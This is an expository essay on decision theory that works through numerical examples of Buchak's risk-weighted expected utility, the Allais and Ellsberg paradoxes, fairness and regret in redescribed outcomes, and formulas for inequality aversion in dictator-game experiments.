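Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, discusses another, less flattering explanation of the choices, proposed by the philosopher James Joyce. On his account, people feel that a sure million is already theirs, so they count ending up with nothing as a loss and give that loss too much weight. In the second choice, they have nothing to lose yet. Buchak agrees that choosing for this reason would be irrational. She cites a 2003 study in which Adam Oliver gave 38 people Allais's choices with health outcomes in place of money. Fourteen showed the pattern, and seven of them explained both their choices. Two gave reasons that fit a risk function, two gave reasons that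 fit Joyce's account, and three gave a mixture. That is far too few people to tell which reason is more common, but it suggests that the same choices can reflect a considered attitude in one person and a shifting reference point in another.

Even if this attitude to risk is real, it might still fit the expected utility formula. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak responds to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who found a way to redescribe outcomes so that Rhoda maximises expected utility. Pettigrew treats $5 million won in one gamble as a different outcome from $5 million won in another, and builds the risk weight into its utility. In the 99 percent gamble, the 10 percent chance of $5 million has a weight of 0.01, a tenth of its probability, so its utility falls from 2 to 0.2. The 89 percent chance of $1 million has a weight of 0.9701, so its utility rises from 1 to 1.09. The expected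 utility is then 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.9901, which equals the gamble's risk-weighted value.

But $5 million now has a lower utility than $1 million. If we first subtract 2 from all of Rhoda's original utilities, which should make no difference, $5 million has the higher utility again. Buchak objects that numbers whose order depends on an arbitrary zero point cannot represent what Rhoda wants. This seems right, and it is a good example of how redescription can preserve the formula but make the utilities meaningless.

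### Choosing in steps

A more serious objection is that people like Rhoda can do worse than they need to when they choose in stages. In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs (2015) argues that violating the principle can lead someone to adopt one plan when another available plan would turn out better whatever happened.

Rhoda's numbers give a case of that kind. She is about to choose between the sure million and the 99 percent gamble when someone offers her $100 to find out first whether her ticket is one of the eleven that matter. If it isn't, she will get a million either way. If it is, the gamble becomes a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. That is worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 to her, and the sure million is worth only 1, so she will take the gamble. She can therefore predict that looking will leave her with the 99 percent gamble plus $100. She prefers the sure million to that,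 so she turns down the $100 and the information. Yet she could have looked, taken the sure million whatever she learned, and been $100 richer on every ticket.

Buchak replies that this depends on what counts as one of Rhoda's options. If a person can only choose what to do now, and must treat her later choices as she would treat somebody else's, then looking and still taking the million is not one of Rhoda's options, because she knows what she will do once she has looked. She is like two people who would both gain from an arrangement that neither can make the other keep, which is unfortunate but does not make either of them irrational. If a person can instead adopt a plan and stick to it, Rhoda can resolve to take the million, look at the ticket and collect her $100.

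Buchak concedes that her theory rules out believing both that a rational person treats her later choices as fixed and that it is irrational to end up with a worse plan than she could have had. Some people will want to keep both views.

Both ways out have drawbacks. Most people regard their future choices as their own, which favours sticking to a plan. But to stick to hers, Rhoda would have to turn down a gamble that she now values at 1.65 and take a million that she values at 1, because of 89 tickets that she knows she doesn't hold. An expected utility maximiser never has to act against her current preferences to keep to a plan.

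Briggs also points out that Rhoda finds it harder to simplify her decisions. In one example, someone considers buying a frozen yoghurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. The cursed outcomes have utilities between −50 and −30, and the others between 10 and 30. An expected utility maximiser can replace any group of outcomes with its average. Rhoda often cannot, because the weight she gives an outcome depends on how it ranks against the others. Buchak answers that Rhoda can still treat a group separately if its members are next to each other in the ranking. She can therefore consider how bad a cursed yoghurt would be without thinking about the uncursed ones, but she cannot consider yoghurts with a topping separately, because some of them are among the worst outcomes and others among the best.

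### A whole life of other risks

This restriction causes trouble for the Allais choices themselves, because winning a million dollars can lead to many different outcomes. The winner might fall ill, lose the money in a lawsuit or have a wonderful life. The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argued that Rhoda has to take all these possibilities into account, and that even the guaranteed million is therefore a gamble.

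They replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. If each curve has a standard deviation of 0.2, Rhoda values the sure million at 0.887 and the 99 percent gamble at 0.900, so she now takes the gamble and the Allais pattern disappears. A standard deviation of 0.2 is very little uncertainty, since a life with the million has only about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of turning out worse than the life she could expect without it. No other power of p restores the pattern when the standard deviation is 0.2 or more, but powers between about 2.05 and 2.9 do when it is 0.1.

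Rhoda's refusal of the small bet is just as easily reversed. Suppose she values each dollar equally and her wealth at the end of the year already follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,000. Adding the $110 bet then improves her prospects by about $1.90, so she should accept it. The bet hardly changes her worst results, which depend mostly on the uncertainty she already faces.

Buchak's first reply to Thoma and Weisberg is that they drew the wrong curves. For most people, $5 million is probably worth much less than twice what $1 million is worth, perhaps only 1.3 times as much. The curves should also be lopsided, because life with a million will probably be great but has a small chance of going badly, while life without it will probably be fine and has a small chance of being great. With these changes, r(p) = p² produces the Allais pattern again, at a spread Buchak gives as 0.17.

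Buchak's critics answered that the lopsided curve has a standard deviation of about 0.106, not 0.17, because making a bell curve lopsided also narrows it. That is close to the value Buchak had agreed was implausibly small. Her curves still imply only about 1 chance in 3 million that a person who wins the million has a life no better than the one they could expect without it, which is far too low for anyone who might get seriously ill.

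Buchak's other reply is that people take Allais's question at face value. In a thought experiment we normally ignore unstated complications, and people who choose the sure million seem to treat it as risk-free. Experimenters have also found the same pattern with health and school grades, which people are more likely than money to value for their own sake. On this view, the choices reveal a reasonable way of thinking about risk that expected utility theory leaves out, even if nobody faces such a simple choice in real life.

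This is the better reply, but it makes the Allais choices weak evidence about how anyone should act in real life. Rhoda's attitude to risk can still make a practical difference. Suppose she faces the critics' bell curves, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and is offered an even chance of $5 million or nothing. An expected utility maximiser with her utilities would value this gamble the same as the sure million. Rhoda values it at about 0.44, half as much as the million. Her attitude to risk matters little for a 1 percent chance of nothing or a $100 bet, because her other risks are so much larger, but it still matters for a coin toss that could change her whole life.

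Briggs (2015), reviewing Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, suggests that its theory might supplement expected utility theory instead of replacing it, with different ideals of rationality suited to different circumstances.

### Putting the worst outcome first

Some people want more protection than any of Buchak's risk functions provides. Under an old rule called maximin, they would choose the option with the best worst outcome. Buchak's formula can represent this rule if r is zero for every probability below 1, but a person who follows it ignores every outcome except the worst. They would be indifferent between a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of $5 million, since both could leave them with nothing.

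*Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) removes this defect by letting the weights become infinite. One function that does this is r(p) = −log(1 − p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. The worst outcome then has infinite weight, so if two options have different worst outcomes, the person prefers the option whose worst outcome is better. If their worst outcomes are the same, that part cancels and the person compares the rest using finite weights. Increasing the chance of a better outcome therefore always makes a gamble better, which is not true under maximin.

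Someone with this risk function takes Allais's sure million however large the top prize is. In the second choice, both options can leave them with nothing, so the finite weights determine their choice. With Rhoda's utilities, the 10 percent chance of $5 million has a value of 0.211 and the 11 percent chance of $1 million has a value of 0.117, so they choose the chance of $5 million, which fits the Allais pattern.

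Such preferences violate the continuity axiom. This person would also take a certain dollar over a gamble that pays $5 million 999,999 times in a million and nothing otherwise. Hardly anyone feels that way about money, although some people may feel that way about a catastrophe. Even then, the infinite weight makes a difference only if a person's choice affects how bad the worst outcome could be, because a catastrophe that is possible whatever they do cancels out of the comparison.

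### How firm is the pattern?

The need for such additions to expected utility theory depends partly on how reliably people make Allais's choices. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the pattern is fragile. It appeared in 38 experiments and was reversed in 16. The other 27 showed no clear pattern.

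Blavatskyy and colleagues found the usual pattern more often when the prizes were large and hypothetical, when the middle prize was close to the top one, and when the experimenters listed the probabilities instead of describing a draw in stages. The reverse pattern was more likely when the risky option split its probability equally between the best and worst outcomes.

A risk function can explain some of this variation. Rhoda stops showing the Allais pattern once the top prize is worth 2.99 times as much to her as the middle one, so it should appear more often when those prizes are close together. But no convex risk function can produce the reverse pattern. The effect of the wording is also awkward for Buchak, because the odds are the same however the experimenter describes them. At least some of these people were probably responding to the description and not acting on a settled attitude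 to risk. (Whether they would stand by their choices on seeing the conflict is a separate matter.)

Allais devised a second kind of example, which economists call the common ratio effect. In a well-known version by Kahneman and Tversky, people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000. But when the experimenter divides both chances by four, many prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, dividing both chances by four also divides both expected utilities by four, so the better option should stay the same.

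Rhoda does not show this effect. In the first choice she takes the $3,000 if it is worth more than 0.8² = 0.64 times as much to her as $4,000. In the second the weights are 0.25² = 0.0625 and 0.20² = 0.04, and their ratio is again 0.64, so the same threshold applies. Any risk function that is a power of p likewise gives the same threshold in both choices. Tversky and Kahneman's weights do produce the effect, as long as $3,000 is worth between about 61 and 90 percent as much as $4,000. A theory that covers both of Allais's examples therefore needs the right shape of risk function as well as the right degree of caution.

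Random errors in people's choices may also explain part of the common ratio effect. People who face the same choice twice often answer differently. Suppose a woman prefers the $3,000 in both choices, but random errors affect how attractive each option seems to her. Dividing the chances of winning by four also divides the true difference in value between the options by four, but the errors stay the same size. If she takes the $3,000 in the first choice 80 percent of the time, she will take it in the second only about 58 percent of the time. She will then show the common ratio pattern about 33 percent of the time and its reverse only 12 percent of the time, even though her underlying preferences obey the independence axiom.

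To avoid this problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues asked people in a 2024 study to value gambles instead of choosing between them. With the prizes above, a participant would name the sure amount that is as good as an 80 percent chance of $4,000, and then the amount for which a 25 percent chance is as good as a 20 percent chance of $4,000. An expected utility maximiser names the same amount both times. The researchers found no systematic common ratio effect on average, though individuals varied a lot, and those whose valuations showed the effect were more likely to show it in their choices too.

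Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, replied in April that the conclusion depends on how people make errors. If people make errors in valuing whole gambles, like the woman in the example, ordinary choice tests are indeed biased. But if a person's utilities for money vary from moment to moment, her preferences obey independence at every moment, and she should take the $3,000 equally often in both choices. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also prove that valuation tests can go wrong, because under some plausible kinds of error the two average valuations will differ even for people who maximise expected utility, unless those people are exactly risk-neutral.

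One proposed test counts a violation only when the majority switches sides. The woman who takes the $3,000 in 80 percent of her choices and then in 58 percent passes, because she takes it more than half the time in both cases. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied this test to 143 earlier experiments and found the common ratio effect in 41 percent of them and the reverse in 7 percent. In the data McGranaghan and her colleagues collected, the effect and its reverse each had a prevalence of 10 percent.

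The 41 percent is hard to dismiss as random error, and the test may even miss real violations that reduce a majority without reversing it. But in the newer data, which cover a wider range of prizes and odds, the effect is no more common than its opposite. Echenique and Tserenjigmid accept that earlier researchers had mostly looked where the effect is easiest to find. The evidence supports real violations of independence in certain kinds of gamble, but not a general human preference for certainty that one risk function could capture. Buchak's theory can accommodate this variety because it allows each person a different risk function, but this also makes the theory harder to test.

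### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg published a different puzzle in 1961, which challenges the formula's probabilities instead of its utilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. When a winning bet pays $100, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that the probability of black is below one third, and the second implies that it is above one third. The only outcomes are $100 and nothing, so no change to the utilities can remove the conflict. Buchak's risk function cannot remove it either, because it needs a definite probability for each colour. Some theorists conclude that a reasonable person need not have such probabilities. The economists David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa developed Choquet expected utility for these cases. Buchak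 explains that it attaches weights directly to events such as drawing a black ball, without first giving them probabilities.

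## Fairness and the mother with one treat

Caution about one's own money may explain the Allais choices, but people also violate the independence axiom when they have nothing to gain themselves. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, and would rather give it to either than let it go to waste. Yet she would rather toss a coin than hand the treat to one of them.

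Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a case of this kind against the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi had argued that if a society and its members all obey the axioms, and the society prefers whatever its members unanimously prefer, then the value of an option to the society is a weighted sum of its utilities to the members. Diamond thought that a society should also give people a "fair shake". Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, made the case about a family and added what happens after the toss. Abigail wins, and Benjamin argues that since their mother preferred tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, she should toss again. She replies that he has had his chance.

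Suppose the mother assigns a utility of 10 to Abigail having the treat and 10 to Benjamin having it. The coin toss is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, the same as giving the treat to either child. No other utilities would make the toss better than both alternatives, because the average of two numbers is never greater than both.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abigail | Abigail | Abigail |
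| Toss for it | Abigail | Benjamin |

The two options have the same result on heads. On tails they differ only in which child gets the treat, and the mother is indifferent about that, so the independence axiom requires her to be indifferent between the options too. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, point out that Buchak's risk function cannot explain her preference for the coin toss either, because it never makes a gamble worth more than its best prize. A term for how equally people end up cannot explain it, since only one child gets the treat in either case. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* proves that even very weak forms of a preference for equal chances contradict the axiom.

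Paul Samuelson defended independence in 1952 by arguing that if a coin lands heads, it does not land tails, so what would have happened on tails should not "contaminate" our view of what happens on heads. The mother can answer that it matters to her whether the child who goes without could have won. Bradley and Stefánsson give a more serious example of a hospital with one kidney and two patients who have equal claims to it. Most of us would think the death of the patient who went without was less bad if the hospital had drawn lots.

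### Making the toss part of the outcome

John Broome's solution is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Abigail gets it by a fair toss" and "Abigail gets it by decree" become different outcomes, and the mother can assign a utility of 12 to the first and 10 to the second. If she does the same for Benjamin, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 12 + ½ × 12 = 12, which is more than the 10 from a decree, so she should toss. She no longer violates independence, because the toss and the decree now have different outcomes on heads as well as on tails.

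This also gives her an answer to Benjamin. Once Abigail has won, handing over the treat is worth 12. A second toss could not be worth more, and would probably be worth less, since a toss that the loser can have repeated is hardly fair. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes a related point about choices over time. Before we call someone like the mother irrational for ending up badly off by her own standards, we need to know whether she values a fair chance for itself or only for what it leads to. If she values it for itself, she loses nothing she wants by refusing the second toss.

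Many people are less steady than she is. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) ran a laboratory experiment in which equal chances conflicted with equal results. The most common pattern was to choose fair chances before the draw and switch to the fairer result after it. The switching did not fade with experience. These people may have been inconsistent, or they may have thought all along that fairness requires different things before and after a draw. Either way, a fixed bonus for "by a fair toss" does not describe their choices.

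### Regret and the last apple

Redescription can also accommodate the Allais choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows how to do this by adding regret to the description of winning nothing after turning down a sure prize. Winning nothing is then a different outcome in the first choice than in the second, so independence no longer connects the two choices.

However, the regret may have to be very large. Let nothing, $1 million and $5 million again have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and let R be the utility of winning nothing after refusing a sure million. The 99 percent gamble then has an expected utility of 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.01 × R, or 1.09 + 0.01R, so the sure million is better only if R is below −9. This means that, compared with winning nothing without regret, winning nothing with regret must be more than nine times as bad as winning $1 million is good.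 If $5 million has only 1.3 times the utility of $1 million, R still has to be below −2.

If someone feels this much regret, it should show in her other choices. With the original utilities, a 90 percent chance of $5 million is worth less than 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 to her, so she should prefer the sure million. Rhoda, the cautious person with r(p) = p², has no regret term and values the same gamble at 1.62, so she should take it.

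The cause of the regret also matters. Suppose it comes from learning that the other option would have won, and the organiser shows each player her ticket. In the second choice, a player who takes the 10 percent chance of $5 million and draws ticket 1 will now see that the other option would have paid her $1 million. She should feel the same regret as in the first choice, so R enters both calculations. The first choice still requires R to be below −9, but the second now requires it to be above −9, so the contradiction returns. On this account, people who expect to see their tickets should stop making Allais's choices. But if the regret comes from turning down a guarantee, as Bradley and Stefánsson describe it, seeing the ticket should make no difference.

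The economist Amartya Sen described a case that involves no risk. A polite guest will take an apple from a bowl that holds two, but if there is only one he takes nothing. His choice between an apple and no apple depends on what else is in the bowl, which economists call menu dependence. No single ranking of "an apple" and "nothing" fits both choices, but a ranking that distinguishes "the last apple" from "an apple with another left over" does. In a variant, the guest prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when offered both apples. These choices violate transitivity unless we count "taking the big apple and leaving the small one" as a separate outcome.

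### When redescription goes too far

If we can always add another detail to the description of an outcome, no choice will violate the axioms. Broome gives the example of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather go to Rome than climb mountains, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather climb mountains than stay at home, because staying at home when he could have gone climbing would be cowardly. We can remove the circle by treating "staying at home after refusing the mountains" as a fourth outcome. But if we do this for every pair of options, nobody can have circular preferences, and transitivity rules nothing out. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović credits Broome with the warning that redescription can make the requirements of rationality vacuous.

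According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists accept this consequence and treat expected utility as a way of organising what we know about a person's beliefs and desires. They can then no longer use it to show that anyone has made a mistake. Others look for a limit on redescription. Broome proposes that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. This lets us distinguish getting the treat by a fair toss from getting it by decree. But if the mother insisted on tossing a silver coin instead of an equally fair copper one, we would have to count her preference as a violation of the theory, because the choice of coin doesn't justify a preference.

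This rule needs a judgement about which differences matter, and the axioms don't supply one. Broome therefore rejects the view, common among followers of David Hume, that every coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* disputes this, arguing that decision theory assumes the description of a choice already includes everything relevant to the person making it.

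Both sides seem to be right about different uses of the theory. To predict what the mother with the silver coin will do, we have to include her preference for silver, however odd. But we can't say whether she is making a mistake without a view about whether the metal is worth caring about.

Broome also raised a more technical problem. The usual proofs that a person has a utility function require preferences over every combination of the outcomes, including options that give the same outcome whatever happens. Once "Abigail gets it by a fair toss" is an outcome, the mother must have a preference about an option that produces it on both heads and tails. That option is impossible, because if Abigail gets the treat however the coin lands, there was no fair toss. The regret outcome raises the same problem, since the proofs require preferences about lotteries that offer "nothing, after refusing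 a sure million" as a prize when nobody refused anything.

It is hard to see what such a preference could be, but we may not need it to measure the value of fairness. Suppose the mother can either give Abigail a treat that she knows is good or toss a coin for a sealed one that may be spoiled. Let a spoiled treat be worth 0 and a good one given by decree be worth 10. If she is indifferent when the sealed treat has a 1 in 6 chance of being spoiled, then a 5/6 chance of a good treat won by a fair toss is worth 10, so a good treat won that way is worth 12. The mother could actually face this choice. The objection does show that the standard proofs no longer guarantee a consistent set of such values, so anyone who redescribes outcomes needs a different proof or has to check the values against further choices.

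### Too many utility functions, or none

Buchak rejects redescription as a way of handling risk. She argues that if we count an outcome as different whenever it comes from a different option, far too many utility functions fit. If the toss is worth 12 to the mother, she could value the two ways it might turn out at 12 and 12, at 20 and 4, or at 1,012 and −988. Since neither outcome occurs in any other option, we could not learn from her other choices which pair is right, and the numbers would not help us predict those choices. If we instead treat outcomes of different options as the same, we may bring back the original contradiction, and then no utility function fits.

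Pettigrew defends expected utility theory in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015) by building Buchak's risk weights into the utilities of the prizes. The same prize won in two gambles then counts as two outcomes, but the weights fix how their utilities are related. As he explains in *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, a full set of preferences therefore still determines the person's probabilities and, apart from the choice of scale, their utilities.

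Buchak also objects that a utility should measure how much someone wants an end, whereas Pettigrew attaches utilities to a mixture of the end and the means. Pettigrew replies with Bernard Williams's example of a person who may reasonably think it worse to kill a prisoner than to let a firing squad kill him, although the prisoner dies either way. How something comes about can therefore be part of what a person cares about. The mother's fair toss supports this reply equally well, since she can care about how the treat is allocated as well as who gets it.

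But this only shows that means can matter, and Pettigrew needs them to matter in exactly the way the risk function implies. The two theories therefore predict the same choices, so no observation could favour one over the other. His method also doesn't help with the mother's case. If giving the treat to either child for certain is worth 10, the toss is still worth 10, as it is in Buchak's theory. To value the toss at 12, he would have to add a separate rule about fairness.

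### Valuing what might have been

Bradley and Stefánsson think labeling one outcome "fair" isn't enough, because the label doesn't explain what makes it fair. They propose that people care about what would have happened as well as what did. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory assigns a desirability to any statement about the world, and they extend it to statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. Jeffrey's theory also suits redescription better than the usual theory does, because it doesn't require preferences over every combination of outcomes and states.

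Compare two statements that the mother might consider after the coin lands heads and Benjamin gets the treat:

- Benjamin gets it, and Abigail would have got it on tails.
- Benjamin gets it, and he would also have got it on tails.

The events are the same in both, but she can give the first a desirability of 12 and the second 10. If she assigns the same values when Abigail wins, the toss is worth 12 and a decree 10. Regret has a similar structure, since winning nothing is worse when a different choice would have guaranteed a prize. One idea therefore covers both kinds of case, whereas Broome adds regret and fairness as two unrelated features.

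Bradley and Stefánsson say that the mother maximises desirability but not expected utility. As they define it, expected utility requires that only what actually happens matters, and that the value of what would happen on heads does not depend on what would happen on tails. They prove that the second requirement implies that learning what would happen under one condition is never evidence about what would happen under another. But suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and someone about to open the left box learns that the right one would have won. She can infer that the left box is empty. A defender of expected utility can reply that the theory should start from where the prize is, because it was never meant to apply to conditions like "if I open the left box". On that approach, the inference causes no trouble.

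Whether the mother maximises expected utility depends partly on how much we include in an outcome. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to complete lists of what would happen under each possibility, and shows that someone who cares about what might have happened can satisfy all of them. The mother's preferences look menu-dependent, like the guest's, only when we describe them in terms of what actually happened.

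The proposal improves on simply labelling outcomes fair or unfair because it identifies the facts that distinguish them. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that it doesn't explain why those facts matter. It also allows the mother to care whether Abigail would have got the treat if it had rained in Paris. Someone still has to judge which counterfactuals are worth caring about, as Broome's rule already required.

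Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, consider whether the missing value belongs instead to the people who receive the chances. Suppose the treat is worth 10 to each child, and a half chance of it is worth 6. A mother who adds up what her children get should toss the coin, since two half chances are worth 12 and one certain treat is worth only 10. This depends on the children's attitude to risk. If they were as cautious as Rhoda, a half chance would be worth only ¼ × 10 = 2.5 to each, and the mother should give the treat to one of them outright. Bradley and Stefánsson find that theories like Buchak's can justify the toss only under quite specific assumptions, and that a theory in which people value chances as goods in themselves does better.

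### Telling a value from a label

The figure of 12 was at first chosen only to fit the mother's preference for tossing. It becomes evidence about her values if we measure it in one choice and it predicts others. If we need a new figure for each choice, the fairness term only records what she chose. Suppose the choice between the good treat and the sealed one gives a figure of 12. Now both treats are sealed, and the one she would give by decree has a 10 percent chance of being spoiled, so it is worth 9. She should still toss if the treat for the toss has a 20 percent chance of being spoiled, because 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, but not if the chance is 30 percent, because 0.7 × 12 = 8.4.

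We also need to check that the term measures fairness. We could offer the mother a coin with heads on both sides and assure her that the children will never find out. If she cares about fairness, this coin is no better than choosing a child herself, so if she is happy to use it, she was probably trying to avoid an argument. If she stops tossing a coin when both children tell her that they don't care about having a chance, she was acting on their values rather than her own. We can test the guest's politeness just as easily by telling him that there are more apples in the kitchen.

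The mother's fairness looks like a real value that the original description left out. She can say what she cares about before anyone sees her choose, and her concern for fairness rules out a two-headed coin and a second toss for Benjamin. Pettigrew's adjusted utilities are just a different way of recording the same preferences, since they make no predictions beyond those of Buchak's risk function. The case for regret is weaker than the case for fairness. Regret often has to be implausibly strong to explain the Allais choices, and people who feel it that strongly should also turn down a 90 percent chance of $5 million.

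## How individuals differ when dividing money with a stranger

The mother with one treat was choosing between two other people, but economists more often ask people to divide money between themselves and a stranger. In the dictator game, one person chooses between possible splits and the other has no say. Many people give up some money so that the stranger gets more, even though nobody can reward or punish them for it.

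The game involves no risk, so a new way of weighting probabilities cannot explain how people divide the money. The utility function has to include what the stranger gets, which breaks none of the axioms. People differ in how much they care about the stranger's payoff, so the function needs parameters that vary from person to person. These parameters describe someone's values only if measuring them in one choice predicts what she does in others.

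### Being behind and being ahead

In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed what became the best-known formula. If the chooser gets x and the stranger gets y, the chooser's utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

where max(y − x, 0) is the amount by which the chooser is behind, or zero if she isn't behind. The parameter α (alpha) is the penalty for each dollar she is behind, and β (beta) is the penalty for each dollar she is ahead.

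Suppose Nadia has β = 0.5 and Victor has β = 0.1. Each can take $8 and leave the stranger $2, or take $6 and leave the stranger $6. The unequal split puts the chooser $6 ahead, so it is worth 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 5 to Nadia and 8 − 0.1 × 6 = 7.4 to Victor. The equal split is worth 6 to both, so Nadia chooses it and Victor takes the $8. Anyone whose β is above one third would also choose the equal split.

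Victor and Nadia also differ when they get less than the stranger. Victor would rather get $5 while the stranger gets $9 than have them both get $4, because the unequal split is worth 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.6 to him. It is worth only 3 to Nadia, so she chooses $4 each, giving up a dollar to stop the stranger from getting $5 more.

Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind (α) at least as much as they mind being ahead (β). They also assumed that β is below 1, since someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead by a dollar. They knew that some people enjoy being ahead, which would make β negative, but assumed that β is at least 0 because such people would hardly affect the results of the games they were studying.

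The formula fails when the chooser can divide a fixed sum however she likes. Giving away a dollar costs her a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so the formula predicts that she will give half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60 percent of people gave something in between. They suggested replacing the straight-line penalty for being ahead with a curved one, which would need another parameter.

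### A search through 526 formulas

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis looked for a better formula by varying both the choices and the candidate functions. Seventy-three students played for course credit in groups of four to eight. Each round offered two splits of two payoffs each, with every payoff drawn at random from 1 to 5 points, so there were 5⁴ = 625 possible games. The students took turns choosing a split and predicting another student's choice, with eight seconds for each response and about 120 responses in all.

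Stanley and colleagues then built 526 utility functions by switching 17 features on or off, such as a separate penalty for being behind. They ranked the functions by a score that improves with a closer fit to the data and worsens with each extra parameter. By convention, a gap of more than 10 points is decisive. Fehr and Schmidt's formula came 292nd, more than 2,000 points behind the best one, which gives split A the utility

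V₁(x − x′)^γ₁ + V₂(y − y′)^γ₂ − α × max(y − x, 0)^γ₃ − β × max(x − y, 0)^γ₃

Here x and y are the two payoffs in split A, and x′ and y′ are the payoffs in the alternative. The exponents γ (gamma) set how quickly each term grows. The table gives the average estimates for the students' own choices and for what they expected of other people before seeing them choose.

| Parameter | What it measures | Own choices | Expected of others |
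|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ | weight on own payoff | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| V₂ | weight on the stranger's payoff | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| α | penalty for being behind | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| β | penalty for being ahead | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| γ₁ | exponent on own payoff | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| γ₂ | exponent on the stranger's payoff | 1.34 | 0.85 |
| γ₃ | exponent on inequality | 1.38 | 0.94 |

An exponent below 1 gives large differences less than proportional weight, and an exponent above 1 gives them more. At 1.34, a four-point difference in the stranger's payoff counts 6.4 times as much as a one-point difference.

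The students minded being ahead much more than being behind, which is the opposite of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. They also wrongly expected one another to mind being behind more. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the penalty for being ahead is a conditional form of altruism, a willingness to help others catch up but not get further ahead.

Stanley and colleagues report that people weight their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's, based on the average ratio among just 30 students after excluding people with negative weights. A few people can raise this average a lot, because someone who puts almost no weight on the stranger has an enormous ratio. The same 30 students gave their own payoff 75.5 percent of the combined weight on average, which suggests a ratio of about three to one. Both measures show that these students cared more about themselves than about the stranger,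 but no single ratio describes how much more.

A third of the students put a negative weight on the stranger's payoff, and 11 percent put a negative weight on their own. Stanley and colleagues conclude that spite is more common than earlier studies found, because most earlier formulas could not detect it. They accept that some of the spite may have been strategic, since students could meet again and might punish each other, but argue that strategy can't explain why someone would lower her own payoff. Boredom could explain that, since the students were choosing quickly and for points. Estimation error probably also inflates the count of spiteful students, because the average weight on the stranger is so close to zero that a small error is enough to make an indifferent student look spiteful.

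### A formula that depends on the alternative

The first two terms of the winning formula compare each payoff with the payoff in the other option, so the value of a split depends on the alternative, which is odd for a utility function. Like the guest who wouldn't take the last apple, someone who follows this formula can prefer split A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Someone with the average exponents from the table can have preferences that violate transitivity. Suppose she gives her own payoff a weight of 1 and the stranger's a weight of 0.9, has no penalties for inequality, and counts losses as much as gains of the same size. She prefers 2 points for herself and 4 for the stranger to a split of 1 and 5, because her gain counts for 1 and the stranger's loss counts for 0.9. For the same reason, she prefers 3 and 3 to 2 and 4. But when she compares 3 and 3 directly with 1 and 5, her gain of 2 points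 counts for 2^0.83 = 1.78 and the stranger's loss counts for 0.9 × 2^1.34 = 2.28, so she prefers 1 and 5.

Most of the students gave the stranger too little weight to produce this particular circle of preferences. It is also unclear how many of them judged each option against the other. A different formula fitted 37 of the 73 students better than the overall winner. It measures payoffs from the midpoint of 3 points and treats falling below it differently from rising above it. This formula cannot produce a circle, because it gives each split the same utility whatever the alternative is. So the search does not show that a good description of these students has to give up transitivity.

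### When one term does the work of another

Leaving a term out of a formula can make the other parameters misleading. Suppose Iris values each dollar the stranger gets at 60 cents and doesn't care about inequality. She values $8 for herself and $2 for the stranger at 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 9.2, and $6 each at 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 9.6, so she takes the equal split, as Nadia did. An economist using Fehr and Schmidt's formula would wrongly infer that she dislikes being ahead.

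Both women next choose between $6 each and $5 for themselves with $9 for the stranger. Iris takes the second option, which she values at 5 + 0.6 × 9 = 10.4, although the economist's formula predicts that she will keep the equal split because the alternative gives her less money and puts her behind. Nadia takes the equal split. The first choice could not distinguish the two women because the same act both helped the stranger and reduced inequality.

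This is why Stanley and colleagues varied the payoffs so widely. When they removed the weight on the stranger's payoff from their formula, the best remaining version scored about 442 points worse. The score worsened by about 233 points when they used the same penalty for being ahead as for being behind, by 193 when they used the same exponent throughout, and by 135 when they fixed everyone's weight on their own payoff at 1.

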